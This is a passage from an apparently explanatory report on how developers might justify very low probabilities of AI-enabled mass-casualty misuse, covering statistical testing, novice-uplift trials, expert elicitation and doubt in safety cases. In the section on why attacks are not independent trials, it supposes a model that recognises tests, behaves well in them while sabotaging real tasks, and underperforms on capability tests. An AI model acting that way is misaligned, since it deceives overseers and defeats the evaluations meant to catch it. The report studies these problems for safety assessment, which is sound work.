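Another approach was to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails independently on one input in a million, two versions fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. But Butler and Finelli showed that no feasible test could confirm the independence. In one of their examples, each version fails about once in 100,000 hours, so independent failures would coincide about once in ten billion hours. If they actually coincided once in ten million hours, a century of testing would probably still reveal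 no double failures.

Researchers could test whether programs fail independently only on less reliable programs, and those did not. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of a program processed a million inputs and failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A developer who multiplies the miss rates of two AI safeguards to estimate how often both will miss is making the same assumption of independence.

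One of Butler and Finelli's calculations is more encouraging for AI. A flight computer must handle ten or more inputs a second correctly, which is why testing it takes so long. A system that received one input a month would need only 16 days of testing to reach the same standard, if each test took a tenth of a second. Serious attempts at mass killing are also rare, at one a year in the running example, so 3,000 trials of the mitigations can provide evidence that would otherwise take 300,000 years of observation. But each trial would take much longer than a tenth of a second, because a realistic attempt takes weeks.

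Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. An observer with no prior opinion who has watched a system run for 1,000 hours without failure should give even odds that it will run for another 1,000 without failure. To give even odds on a billion failure-free hours, the observer would first have to watch a billion. Someone who claims a million hours after a thousand-hour test is relying mostly on what they believed before the test.

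Littlewood and Strigini cite data from several large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 recognises that it is very difficult to show ultra-high reliability by statistical testing.

### What prior knowledge can add

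A developer usually has some idea of how well its mitigations will work, from designing them and from seeing how earlier ones performed, and that knowledge can reduce the number of tests it needs.

A good record with earlier products is only weak evidence that a new product will fail very rarely. In Littlewood and Strigini's simplest model, an observer who starts with no opinion and sees a method succeed ten times out of ten should give the next attempt an 11/12 chance of success. That leaves a one-in-twelve chance of failure, which is too high to support a claim of one in 100,000. The calculation also assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini found no convincing way to measure how similar two software projects are.

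*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains that in conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the prior beliefs they can justify, and the calculation uses the least favourable full set of beliefs consistent with them. Ordinary Bayesian methods require the assessor to say, before testing, how likely every possible failure rate is, which few people could justify.

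Suppose Model M's developer can justify 90 percent confidence, before any tests, that the mitigations let through at most one attempt in 10,000. In the least favourable case, the developer assigns the other 10 percent to a share just above one in 1,000, because clean trials do least to rule out a share that close to the limit. The developer then needs about 830 clean trials, instead of 3,000, to be 95 percent confident that the share is no higher than one in 1,000. If it starts with only 50 percent confidence, it needs about 3,300.

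*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) also found that, for self-driving cars, high prior confidence could cut the number of failure-free test miles needed to a feasible level. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes how researchers have since combined the method with staged release. A company starts with a small deployment to limit the risk and expands it as safe operation supports stronger claims.

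Support for the top-level claim would have to come almost entirely from prior knowledge. A developer that began 90 percent confident that the yearly risk was below one in a million would still need about 83,000 event-free years to become 95 percent confident that it was below one in 100,000. Even the initial 90 percent confidence would be hard to justify for new AI safeguards, which have short records and face opponents trying to defeat them.

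### Why attacks are not independent trials

These calculations all assume that each trial is a fair sample of real use and that no trial affects another, but neither assumption holds well for AI.

Random testing can miss a weakness that an attacker finds by searching. Suppose one in 10,000 kinds of request always gets past Model M's mitigations. A developer that tries 3,000 kinds at random has about a 74 percent chance of missing it. An attacker who keeps looking may eventually find it, and *m* is then 100 percent for that attacker and everyone they tell. The formula uses the share of attackers who find a request that works, but the developer has measured only the share of requests that work.

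Trials can also be too similar to count as independent. Suppose 30 testers make 100 attempts each, and each tester's habits make their attempts tend to succeed or fail together. If the correlation between two attempts by the same tester is only 0.1, the standard correction for clustered samples makes the 3,000 attempts equivalent to about 275 independent ones, which is barely enough to support a claim of 99 percent.

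Test conditions may differ from real ones too. Littlewood and Strigini warned that a program's reliability can vary greatly between sites and that nobody knew how to convert a reliability figure from one environment to another. Customers will connect Model M to software its testers never saw and use it in languages the testers don't speak.

A further problem is that an AI model, unlike a flight computer, might behave well because it has detected a test. Models can pick up clues from a test, as the variable name left in OpenAI's biology test showed.

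Suppose Model M would sabotage one in 100 tasks it believes are real, but recognises 99.9 percent of tests and behaves well in them. It would then have about a 97 percent chance of completing 3,000 tests without sabotage. A harmless model would always complete them without sabotage, so a clean record hardly helps to tell the two apart. Even with 30,000 tests, Model M would have a 74 percent chance of a clean record.

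A model that recognises a capability test could also underperform, which would make Δ*p* look too small. More tests of the same kind don't help much with either problem. The developer needs tests that look more like real work, perhaps built from records of real tasks, and an estimate of how often the model still recognises them.

### Capability tests and human trials

Capability tests provide only indirect evidence about Δ*p* because they measure how well a model answers questions or completes tasks, whereas Δ*p* depends on what a person with bad intentions can do with the answers. A more direct method is to give some novices an AI model and others only the internet, then compare what they achieve.

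AI seems to help novices a great deal with biology tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that people with limited training in biology could perform at or above expert level with AI's help. Laboratory results show a much smaller effect.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public laboratory trial of this kind. The researchers randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, into two groups for eight weeks. Both groups could use the internet, but only one could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers switched off. The participants received no protocols or coaching. They worked on five tasks that together modelled making a virus from a known genetic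 sequence.

Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). Too few people succeeded in either group to conclude that AI is useless. The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95 percent interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues calculated afterwards that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

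The group with AI was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, and 68.8 percent of its members succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 percent of the others. Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in an analysis they planned after seeing the results, and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely. The 95 percent interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have reduced the chance of success by about a quarter or more than doubled it.

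A developer that used this interval to set its mitigations would get very different answers depending on which value in it they chose. For example, suppose an attack has five steps and an unaided attacker has a 25 percent chance of completing each one, so the whole attack has about a 0.1 percent chance of success. Everything in this example is illustrative except the trial's estimates. With one serious attempt a year and Model M's usual limit, the mitigations must stop the following shares of attempts.

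| Effect of AI on the chance of success | Share to stop if the effect applies once to the whole attack | Share to stop if it applies to each of the five steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.74 times as likely | None | None |
| 1.42 times as likely | 98 percent | 99.8 percent |
| 2.62 times as likely | 99.4 percent | 99.99 percent |

The developer might need no mitigations, or might have to stop all but one attempt in about 12,000. The last column may be too pessimistic, because gains on separate steps don't necessarily multiply. The pooled analysis gave a ratio of 1.32 for completing all three core tasks, which is lower than the ratio for a single typical task, but the trial was too small to show whether gains multiply.

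Hong and colleagues say their results may not be a suitable worst-case estimate. Forty percent of the participants with AI never uploaded an image for it to analyse, and those who used AI more did no better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. More skilled users, newer models or easier tools might therefore produce a larger effect. The trial also provided a working laboratory, which a real attacker would have to set up.

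### Safeguard tests and records of use

Safeguard tests give more direct evidence about *m* than any other source, but only for attackers like the ones the developer hired. The developer can allow for this by hiring better attackers than it expects to face and giving them extra help, such as details of how the safeguards work. Engineers similarly design structures to carry more than the expected load.

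Littlewood and Strigini doubted that this reasoning transfers to software, which normally has no equivalent of load. AI safeguards may be a partial exception, since an attacker's skill and persistence are a rough measure of load. If a safeguard holds against experts for three months, it probably holds against most novices for two weeks. That is still a judgement, because a novice might happen to find an attack that no expert thought to try.

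Records of use are most informative about things that happen often. Suppose Model M has carried out 30 million tasks as an agent without sabotaging any of them. By the 3/*N* rule, the rate of sabotage is probably below one in ten million tasks. If customers give it 100 million tasks a year, a rate at that limit would still mean ten acts of sabotage a year. The record provides no evidence about whether any of those acts could kill a thousand people.

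A billion ordinary conversations provide very little evidence about deliberate misuse if they contain only one serious attempt. Flagged accounts can help the developer estimate *n*, the number of serious attempts, but they don't include the attempts the monitor misses. A clean record can also end abruptly. Littlewood and Strigini mention American telephone switches that reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990.

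### Expert estimates

The developer has little choice but to ask experts to estimate the number of serious attempts and much of Δ*p*. Researchers have begun to collect such estimates systematically, mostly for cyberattacks.

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot study in which cybersecurity specialists estimated how likely a criminal group would be to develop and deploy working malware with an AI model's help. The specialists started from a 25 percent chance without AI, then gave an estimate for each of five Cybench tasks, in order of difficulty. They put the chance at 30 to 35 percent with the models of the time, and at 40 to 65 percent with a model that could solve the hardest tasks.

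Only seven specialists answered for every task, and the researchers excluded responses from two people who had misread the question. The participants worked in two groups. For the fourth task, one group's final estimates were between 55 and 60 percent, while the two remaining estimates in the other were both 33 percent. Relative to the 25 percent baseline, the first group's estimated increase was about four times the second's. The first group thought such a model would give many criminals skills they lacked. The second thought tidy exercises reveal little about building real malware, which is messier work. The groups disagreed about what the scores mean, so better scores on the same exercises wouldn't resolve the disagreement.

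*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) is a larger study that covered nine kinds of attack. The researchers approached 43 specialists, and nine agreed to work through one of the attacks, ransomware against a small or medium-sized company. Modeling one attack can require 50 estimates from each person, so for the other eight the researchers used an AI model to simulate five different experts.

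According to the resulting models, the best AI systems of the time increased the expected damage in seven of the nine cases. The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. If the same is true of biological attacks, *n* will be harder to estimate than Δ*p*. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 percent of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70 percent lower. In the full ransomware model, the humans' estimate of the increase in risk could be more than ten times as large as the simulated experts' estimate.

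Some answers were odd. One expert's estimate with AI was a third of the baseline, and another gave the same answer for every level of capability. The researchers also checked whether experts far from the group's average gave wider ranges, as people should when informed colleagues disagree with them. Some did, but others hardly did. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions, and publish them so that experts can see where they disagree.

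Estimates for biology are closer to Model M's claim. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, published in July 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts to forecast the yearly risk, in 2028, of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. Their median forecast was 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI gained certain abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. GovAI estimated that the yearly probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15 to 1.0 percent if AI raised the share of science graduates able to make a pathogen as complex as influenza by ten percentage points and helped them plan an attack.

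Both increases are around one percentage point, or roughly 1,000 times Model M's limit. They are also close to Model M's illustrative one-in-100 risk without mitigations, so that example is plausible. But both estimates rely on expert judgement, and the experts may share the same mistakes. The estimates also concern AI in general rather than any one company's model.

The laboratory trial provides a rare check on this kind of judgement. Before the results were known, biology experts and skilled forecasters predicted that 12 percent of participants without AI and 27 percent of those with it would complete the core tasks. Both predictions were too high. The forecasts also implied a 15-point advantage for AI, but the trial found none. The trial was too small to prove them wrong about the advantage, but it gives no reason to trust their figures to within a factor of two.

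*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a report from a workshop of specialists, describes checking such estimates against reality as a key unresolved challenge. Specialists are scarce, and nobody has established whether skilled forecasters can estimate how much a model helps with one step of an attack. The smallest probabilities may be impossible to check, because finding out whether someone's one-in-100,000 forecasts are too low would require hundreds of thousands of them.

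### Formal proof

A mathematical proof does not require repeated trials. If the developer could prove that Model M never gives dangerous help to an attacker, *m* would be zero. Littlewood and Strigini saw two problems with relying on proofs. Proofs can contain mistakes, and discovering one leaves the true failure rate unknown. More basically, a proof concerns a formal description of a product and its surroundings, which may not match the real thing.

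Proving that an AI model never gives dangerous help would require a formal definition of dangerous help, covering every innocent-looking answer that might contribute to a weapon, and nobody has written one. The developer could prove something narrower, for example that the software never delivers an answer before the monitor has checked it. That would eliminate failures in which an answer bypasses the monitor, but not those in which the monitor misjudges it. If bypasses caused a tenth of all failures, a perfect proof would reduce *m* by a tenth.

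### Why inability arguments are strong and then fade

An inability argument avoids most of these difficulties because it concerns Δ*p* alone. If Model L gives a novice nothing that a search engine doesn't, it adds almost no risk, no matter how many people try or how badly the mitigations perform. Attackers who change tactics still can't extract knowledge that the model doesn't have. The same argument covers customers, employees and thieves, as long as it allows for the capabilities a thief could add through further training.

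These arguments can support the lowest probabilities when there is a wide margin between what the model can do and what an attack requires. Murray and colleagues cite earlier research which found that models rarely solve Cybench tasks that took human teams a long time if they can't solve the quicker ones. Where models gain abilities in that order, a model that fails the easy tasks is very unlikely to manage the hard ones. If testers find that a model can't follow a first-year biology course, they would have to be wrong about a long series of abilities for the model to be dangerous, and a poorly written prompt would be unlikely to explain so many errors.

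As the margin narrows, the argument has to rely on statistics, which can't support such low figures. In the running example, a model needs mitigations once Δ*p* exceeds one in 100,000. Even if none of the 77 people with AI in the laboratory trial had completed the core tasks, their true success rate could have been as high as 4 percent. The remaining steps of an attack would have to reduce that figure about 4,000-fold to reach the threshold. Just to show that AI raises completion by less than one percentage point, a trial would need roughly 3,000 people in each group, forty times as many as this one had. Even then, if AI made no difference, the trial would have only a 50 percent chance of showing that the increase was below one point.

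The margin in biology is already narrow. Hong and colleagues note that frontier models outperform experts on several tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. A developer of such a model can't argue that the model lacks the knowledge, only that novices can't turn that knowledge into laboratory work. The trial gives some support to this argument for models from mid-2025, but the argument now depends on the users as well as the model, and people get better at using AI. Near the threshold, a better prompt or extra software might also reveal an ability that the testers missed.

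When the inability argument fails, the developer needs a different kind of evidence. For Model L, with a Δ*p* of one in a million, a few capability tests and a comparison with a search engine might have been enough. For Model M, with a Δ*p* of 1 percent, the developer needs 115 person-years of failed attacks, which would only just bring the risk down to the limit.

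## How doubt about the argument limits the probability it can support

Suppose Model M's developer pays for 115 person-years of attacks, the mitigations stop all of them, and the developer writes a safety case that puts the added risk at one in 100,000 a year. That figure is the risk if the argument is sound, but the hired attackers might all have overlooked a method that real ones would use, or someone might have copied a number wrongly. An estimate of the actual risk must allow for such mistakes, and when the stated probability is very small, the allowance can be much larger than that probability.

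### Adding the risk from a flawed argument

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, divide the probability of a catastrophe into two parts:

$$R = (1-q)\,r_{\text{sound}} + q\,r_{\text{flawed}}$$

Here *R* is the total probability of the catastrophe, *q* is the chance that the argument is flawed, *r*<sub>sound</sub> is the risk if the argument is sound, and *r*<sub>flawed</sub> is the risk if it is flawed. A risk report normally gives only *r*<sub>sound</sub>.

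In one example, a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Suppose the report's argument has a one-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, and a catastrophe would have a one-in-1,000 chance of happening if the argument were flawed. The total probability of a catastrophe is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

For Model M, suppose there is a 1 percent chance of a flaw so serious that the mitigations give no protection at all. Without protection, Model M adds one in 100 a year to the probability of a thousand-death event, so the total is:

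$$0.99 \times \frac{1}{100{,}000} + 0.01 \times \frac{1}{100} \approx 0.00011$$

This is about 1.1 in 10,000, or eleven times the claimed probability, and nearly all of it comes from the second term. The result depends heavily on the chance of a flaw in the argument.

| Chance of a flaw that removes all protection | Total added risk per year | Compared with the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 1 in 990 | 101 times |
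| 1 percent | 1 in 9,100 | 11 times |
| 0.1 percent | 1 in 50,000 | 2 times |
| 0.01 percent | 1 in 91,000 | 1.1 times |

The two terms are equal when the chance of a flaw in the argument is about 0.1 percent, and the claimed figure accounts for most of the total only below that point. The developer has to be about 99.99 percent sure of its argument before the total comes within 10 percent of the claimed figure.

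Better mitigations can't make up for a doubtful argument. If the argument has a 1 percent chance of being flawed, and a mass-casualty event has a 1 percent chance of happening if it is, the resulting risk is one in 10,000. That is ten times Model M's limit of one in 100,000, even if the safety case claims a risk of zero.

Neither allowance for uncertainty described earlier covers this problem. A simulation that draws each input from a range still assumes that the formula is right. The 95 percent confidence from 3,000 clean trials allows for luck in the trials but assumes that they resemble real attacks.

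Safety engineers use the same formula and call it the "chain of confidence". Bloomfield (2024) applies it to the probability that a safety system fails when needed. The first risk in the formula becomes the target failure rate, and the second becomes the worst failure rate possible if the engineers have misjudged the system.

A flaw could also mean that the true risk is lower than the claim, but Ord and colleagues argue that when the claim is extremely low, almost any other value is higher. Model M's risk can fall by at most one in 100,000 but can rise by nearly one in 100. If the 1 percent chance of a flaw is split evenly between the case where Model M adds no risk and the case where the mitigations don't work, the total risk is still six times the claim.

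A better objection is that few flaws would remove all protection. If a flaw means that the mitigations stop 90 percent of attempts instead of 99.9 percent, it raises the risk from the claimed one in 100,000 a year to one in 1,000. A 1 percent chance of that flaw only about doubles the claimed risk. The developer needs to know how likely each possible flaw is and how much it would raise the risk.

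### How often careful arguments are wrong

The retraction rate of scientific papers is a rough guide to how often arguments have serious flaws. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1 and 1 percent of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal got as much scrutiny as the best ones. They treat this as a lower bound on the rate of serious flaws, since many such flaws never lead to a retraction. Model M's developer needs the chance of one particular kind of flaw to be below 0.1 percent, so its safety case would have to be more reliable than these papers unless most of the developer's mistakes were minor.

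Ord and colleagues distinguish mistakes in the theory, in the model that applies it, and in the calculations. They estimate from several studies that hospital staff got drug doses wrong about 1 to 2 percent of the time, even though the calculations were simple and lives depended on them.

The yield prediction for the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test is an example of a faulty model. The bomb's designers expected four to eight megatons and got 15, because they had left out the contribution of one form of lithium. They understood the physics and knew the stakes were high.

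Model M's safety case could fail in any of these ways. An analyst might misplace a decimal point. The threat-path formula might omit people who attempt an attack only because they have heard of Model M. The developer's theory that a model's behaviour in tests predicts its behaviour in use might be wrong.

Particle physics has the closest precedent for a safety argument about a tiny probability of mass death. Before an American collider opened, physicists considered whether it could create "strange matter" that would convert the whole Earth into more of it. They put the probability below two in a billion per year of operation. Ord and colleagues counted about 30 steps in the argument. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 percent.

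The argument relied partly on the fact that natural collisions had never destroyed the Earth, which was a mistake because nobody would be here to observe a world where they had. Two other researchers noticed this after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected estimate was below one in a trillion a year, so the flaw turned out to be harmless, but it shows that experts can approve a dangerous-looking experiment based on a flawed argument.

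Some physicists have quoted much smaller probabilities. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Michelangelo Mangano, who helped assess the danger from black holes at a later collider, has spoken of probabilities below 10<sup>−40</sup>. No human argument is reliable enough to justify an actual risk estimate that low.

Ord and colleagues also apply their reasoning to their own argument. Even if there is a 90 percent chance that they are wrong and that readers should take reports' figures at face value, a reader of the one-in-a-billion report should still put the probability at about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's figure.

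### Adding up doubts inside a safety case

A developer could estimate its confidence in each part of the argument and combine the results, instead of guessing the chance that the whole argument is flawed. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried this on a published inability argument about cyberattacks, using Assurance 2.0, Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's method for building and assessing safety cases.

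They worked on one small fragment of a safety case. Its main claim is that if AI enables a new type of cyberattack, the developer will detect it and take the system offline within seven days. Three sub-claims support this: the developer will detect the attack within one day, revise the safety case within five more, and shut the system down within another day. Each sub-claim relies on one piece of evidence and one assumption, which makes six parts. The seventh is the assumption that the three sub-claims together are enough to establish the main claim.

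Assurance 2.0 offered two rules for combining confidence. The product rule multiplies the confidence in each part:

$$\text{confidence} = c_1 \times c_2 \times \dots \times c_7$$

The sum-of-doubts rule adds up the doubt in each part, where doubt is one minus confidence, and subtracts the total from one:

$$\text{confidence} \geq 1 - (d_1 + d_2 + \dots + d_7)$$

Barrett and colleagues first used illustrative confidences of 60, 90 and 80 percent for the three pieces of evidence, with similar values for the assumptions. The product rule gave about 20 percent confidence in the fragment. The rule that adds up the doubts gave zero, because they totalled more than one. Barrett and colleagues then worked backwards from a target of 95 percent confidence in the fragment. If confidence is equal in every part, both rules require about 99.3 percent in each. They think this would be extremely difficult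 to achieve, and the fragment is only a small part of a full safety case.

The safety case for Model M requires far more than 95 percent confidence in each part of its argument. Even to keep the chance of a fatal flaw down to 0.1 percent, a seven-part argument would need about 99.986 percent confidence in each part, and a 100-part argument would need 99.999 percent.

Barrett and colleagues caution that their result applies to claims that are independent and "conjunctive", meaning that all of them must be true for the conclusion to hold. Real claims are often related. For instance, the same team and budget might support detection and shutdown, so both might succeed or fail together. Only the product rule assumes independence, although Barrett and colleagues say that both rules do. One minus the sum of the doubts is a lower limit on confidence however the claims are related.

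The rules also penalise thoroughness. Every extra claim with any doubt attached lowers the result, so a developer could seem more confident by leaving steps out. The rules are too pessimistic for many arguments, and Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, no longer recommend either for general use. But they think the product rule gives the right answer for the cyberattack fragment, because each sub-claim assumes that the previous one succeeded.

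### Several lines of argument

A developer can reduce the chance of a fatal flaw by supporting the same claim in more than one way. Bloomfield and Littlewood, in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, compare this to the saying that two heads are better than one.

The physicists who studied black holes at the later collider made three arguments, and their overall conclusion fails only if all three do. First, they argued that any black holes would evaporate. Second, if black holes didn't evaporate, they probably couldn't lose their electric charge, and scientists would already have detected charged ones through the effects of cosmic rays. Third, even if both of those arguments were wrong, black holes dangerous enough to consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see.

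Bloomfield and Rushby now multiply the doubts in arguments of this kind. For example, if testing gives 95 percent confidence that a program contains no unreachable code, and automated analysis gives 90 percent, the combined doubt is 5 percent of 10 percent, or 0.5 percent, which raises confidence to 99.5 percent.

They then multiply that 99.5 percent by their confidence that the two methods are independent. If they are 90 percent confident, the result is about 89.5 percent, which is lower than the 95 percent from testing alone. This seems too low, because the tests are still good evidence even if the second method adds nothing. A fairer calculation would use 99.5 percent if the methods are independent and at least 95 percent if they aren't, for a weighted average of about 99 percent.

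Suppose Model M's developer has two arguments that the added risk is below one in 100,000, and each has a 1 percent chance of a fatal flaw. One might rest on tests of the safeguards and the other on laboratory trials showing that people can't put the model's advice into practice. If the flaws are independent, the chance that both arguments fail is 0.01 percent, and the total risk is about 10 percent above the claim. If a tenth of each argument's 1 percent chance comes from flaws that would defeat both, the chance that both fail rises to about 0.11 percent, and the total risk is about twice the claim.

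The arithmetic is the same as for mitigations that share a failure, and independence is just as hard to establish. Both arguments might use the same list of threat paths or rely on the same model behaving normally in tests. Littlewood and Wright, in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, note that the informal case for using several lines of argument resembles the case for writing several versions of a program. Knight and Leveson found that the failures of such versions were far from independent.

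### A weaker claim, or a probability inside the argument

A developer can also make a weaker claim, which it may be able to hold with more confidence. Barrett and colleagues contrast a strong claim, such as "the system poses no cyber risk", with a weaker one, such as "the probability of more than a stated amount of harm is at most Z percent".

For Model M, a claimed risk of one in 10,000 with a 0.1 percent chance of a fatal flaw in the argument gives a total risk of about 1.1 in 10,000, the same as the original claim of one in 100,000 with a 1 percent chance of a flaw. The weaker claim is more useful to a decision-maker because its stated figure is close to the total. But that figure exceeds the limit, so the developer would have to reduce the risk another way, such as by selling to fewer customers.

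The developer can also bring some of its doubts into the argument. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish *internal* probabilities, which the argument must justify, from *external* ones, which an assessor assigns to the argument afterwards. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), an earlier manifesto for the method, gives an example of a claim that includes its own confidence level, with 95 percent confidence that a system is at least 99.9 percent reliable. When the goal is to establish a probability, Bloomfield and Rushby prefer to argue for it inside the case. Model M's top-level claim already takes this form.

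Suppose that 0.8 percentage points of the developer's 1 percent doubt come from one known possibility, a jailbreak that defeats every safeguard and goes unnoticed for months. Including that possibility in the argument raises the stated risk from one in 100,000 to about nine in 100,000. The claim now fails, but the developer can address the cause. If constant testing and automatic shutdown make such a jailbreak twenty times less likely, its contribution to the risk falls to 0.4 in 100,000.

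The other 0.2 points come from mistakes that nobody has thought of, and they still add two in 100,000 to the probability, which is twice the limit. Ord and colleagues explain that no argument can fully account for the possibility that it is flawed, because that would require another argument about the first one. Including doubts in the argument therefore helps with foreseeable mistakes but always leaves some doubt outside it.

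### Limiting the harm if the argument fails

The developer can also reduce the second term by making a flawed argument less dangerous. Barrett and colleagues suggest emphasizing resilience more for new kinds of attack, because a developer can't be confident of detecting something it can't describe in advance.

Suppose Model M's developer removes so much weapons-related material from the training data that even unrestricted help from the model adds only 0.05 percent to an attempt's chance of success, instead of 1 percent. If the mitigations then fail completely, the risk is one in 2,000 a year. With a 1 percent chance of that failure, the total risk is about 0.55 in 100,000 a year, which is within the limit. Removing the material also helps if someone steals the weights, because the stolen model is less dangerous.

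If there is also a separate 5 percent chance that the filtering made no difference, the total rises to about 1.07 in 100,000, just over the limit. That is still a tenth of the original total, and the developer achieved it without being more than 99 percent sure of anything. This approach seems much more realistic than trying to become 99.99 percent sure of a single argument.

Protection against a flawed argument reduces the second term only if it works in the situations where the argument would be wrong. If the argument already relies on the developer's ability to ban suspicious accounts, for example, the developer can't count that ability again as protection for when the argument fails.

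### The charge that company frameworks are overconfident

Collman, Rogero and Brewer argue in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* that AI companies ignore most of this doubt. They reviewed frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, dated between December 2023 and March 2025. They wrote as individuals for a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that advanced AI could cause human extinction.

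None of the five frameworks stated how much residual risk the company would accept or described a process for estimating it. Collman and colleagues also object that the frameworks treat test results as facts about a model. For example, Google DeepMind wrote of mitigations for models that "pose risks of severe harm", and Collman and colleagues would insert "we assess to" before "pose". A test gives only a lower bound on what a model can do, so the company may not notice that a model has crossed a threshold.

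Collman and colleagues' main complaint is about dangers that nobody has listed. In its policy at the time, Anthropic promised a compelling case that no threat it wasn't evaluating posed a substantial risk. But it left highly persuasive AI out of the policy's commitments because it didn't yet understand the danger well enough. Collman and colleagues argue that when a risk is poorly understood, the estimate should be wide, and the risk shouldn't be left out.

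If a company would accept a risk of only one in 100,000 and releases a model like Model M because its safeguards seem adequate, the formula implies that the company is implicitly assuming the chance of a fatal flaw is below 0.1 percent.

The companies could reply that they never made the claim, since a company can follow its framework without believing that the remaining risk is one in 100,000. This is a fair objection to the word "imply", but companies that make it concede that their frameworks don't show that catastrophe is very unlikely.

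A second reply is that some companies now allow for their own mistakes. OpenAI applied stricter controls to Astra when it couldn't rule out Critical capability, without waiting for a test to prove it. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic describes how likely it thinks some unknown problems are and lists ways its evidence could mislead. These steps improve on the frameworks that Collman and colleagues reviewed, but phrases in the report such as "somewhat unlikely" are far too weak to support a limit like Model M's.

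The most serious reply is that a number might be worse than none. Koessler and colleagues thought that risk estimates were too unreliable to determine decisions, and a company under commercial pressure could publish a low figure and use it to deflect criticism. Collman and colleagues want the numbers even if they are guesses, so that outsiders can criticise them. They expect that honest figures would show that further scaling is reckless, and they suspect that this is why companies don't publish any. Commercial pressure may well be part of the reason, but the difficulty of making good estimates would also explain why companies don't publish them.

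### Whether anyone can measure confidence

NASA researchers Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway doubt that the available methods for calculating confidence in a safety case work. They examined twelve of them in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016). Proponents had usually shown one worked example with a plausible answer, and had rarely tested their method by experiment or against historical cases. Graydon and Holloway made small changes to the examples and found that nine of the twelve methods gave implausible results.

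Bloomfield and Rushby describe flaws in methods for calculating confidence in a safety argument. One method was applied to an argument that a system was safe because its designers had dealt with every hazard on a list. When confidence that the list was complete fell from 85 percent to 0.01 percent, confidence in the system's safety fell only from about 89 to 86 percent. Other methods average their inputs, so the result depends on how the argument is divided. With one sub-claim at 95 percent and another at 50 percent, the average is 72.5 percent. Dividing the stronger sub-claim into ten, each still at 95 percent, raises the average to 90.9 percent, although the evidence hasn't changed.

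Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their method avoids these errors because assessors must first decide whether the argument is logically sound. Assessors would reject an argument before calculating anything if its hazard list was almost certainly incomplete. Bloomfield and Rushby also say that dividing a test campaign into ten parts should lower confidence in each part. Both answers are reasonable, but they leave the most important decisions to human judgement and don't provide the experimental evidence that Graydon and Holloway asked for.

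Graydon and Holloway conclude that such methods need more validation before they help decide whether a critical system enters service. Bloomfield and Rushby also give judgement priority over calculation. They say assessors should check the logic, look hard for objections, and accept the argument only if they believe no credible new information would change their minds. They then use probabilities to compare arguments and find weak points. Barrett and colleagues likewise think the most realistic goal is a detailed shared understanding between developers and regulators. They suggest that the assessor sign a statement explaining why the evidence is sufficient and which doubts they explored.

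The opposing view is that decisions about risk need numbers. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright argue in *Confidence* that nobody can assess risk properly without a quantitative estimate of confidence in the claim. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) similarly argues that people making decisions about AI must work with rough probabilities from experts when doing nothing is also a choice.

Both sides can cite the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. *Big Bang, Low Bar* points out that the engineers who warned against the launch had no large statistical trials to draw on either. Bloomfield and Rushby stress that the engineers' concerns were qualitative and that managers overrode them by relying on numerical estimates that were too low. They also note that a verbal estimate contributed to the failure of the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, because officials interpreted the phrase "fair chance" in different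 ways.

Judgement can't entirely replace numbers when the top-level claim is a number. An assessor who signs a statement that Model M's added risk is below one in 100,000 has to believe that a fatal flaw in the argument is very unlikely, even if the statement gives no probability for one. The assessor only has to decide whether that probability is clearly below 0.1 percent, which doesn't require a precise figure. For a single new argument about safeguards with a short record, it is hard to see how anyone could honestly say that it is.

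## Reviewing the case before a decision

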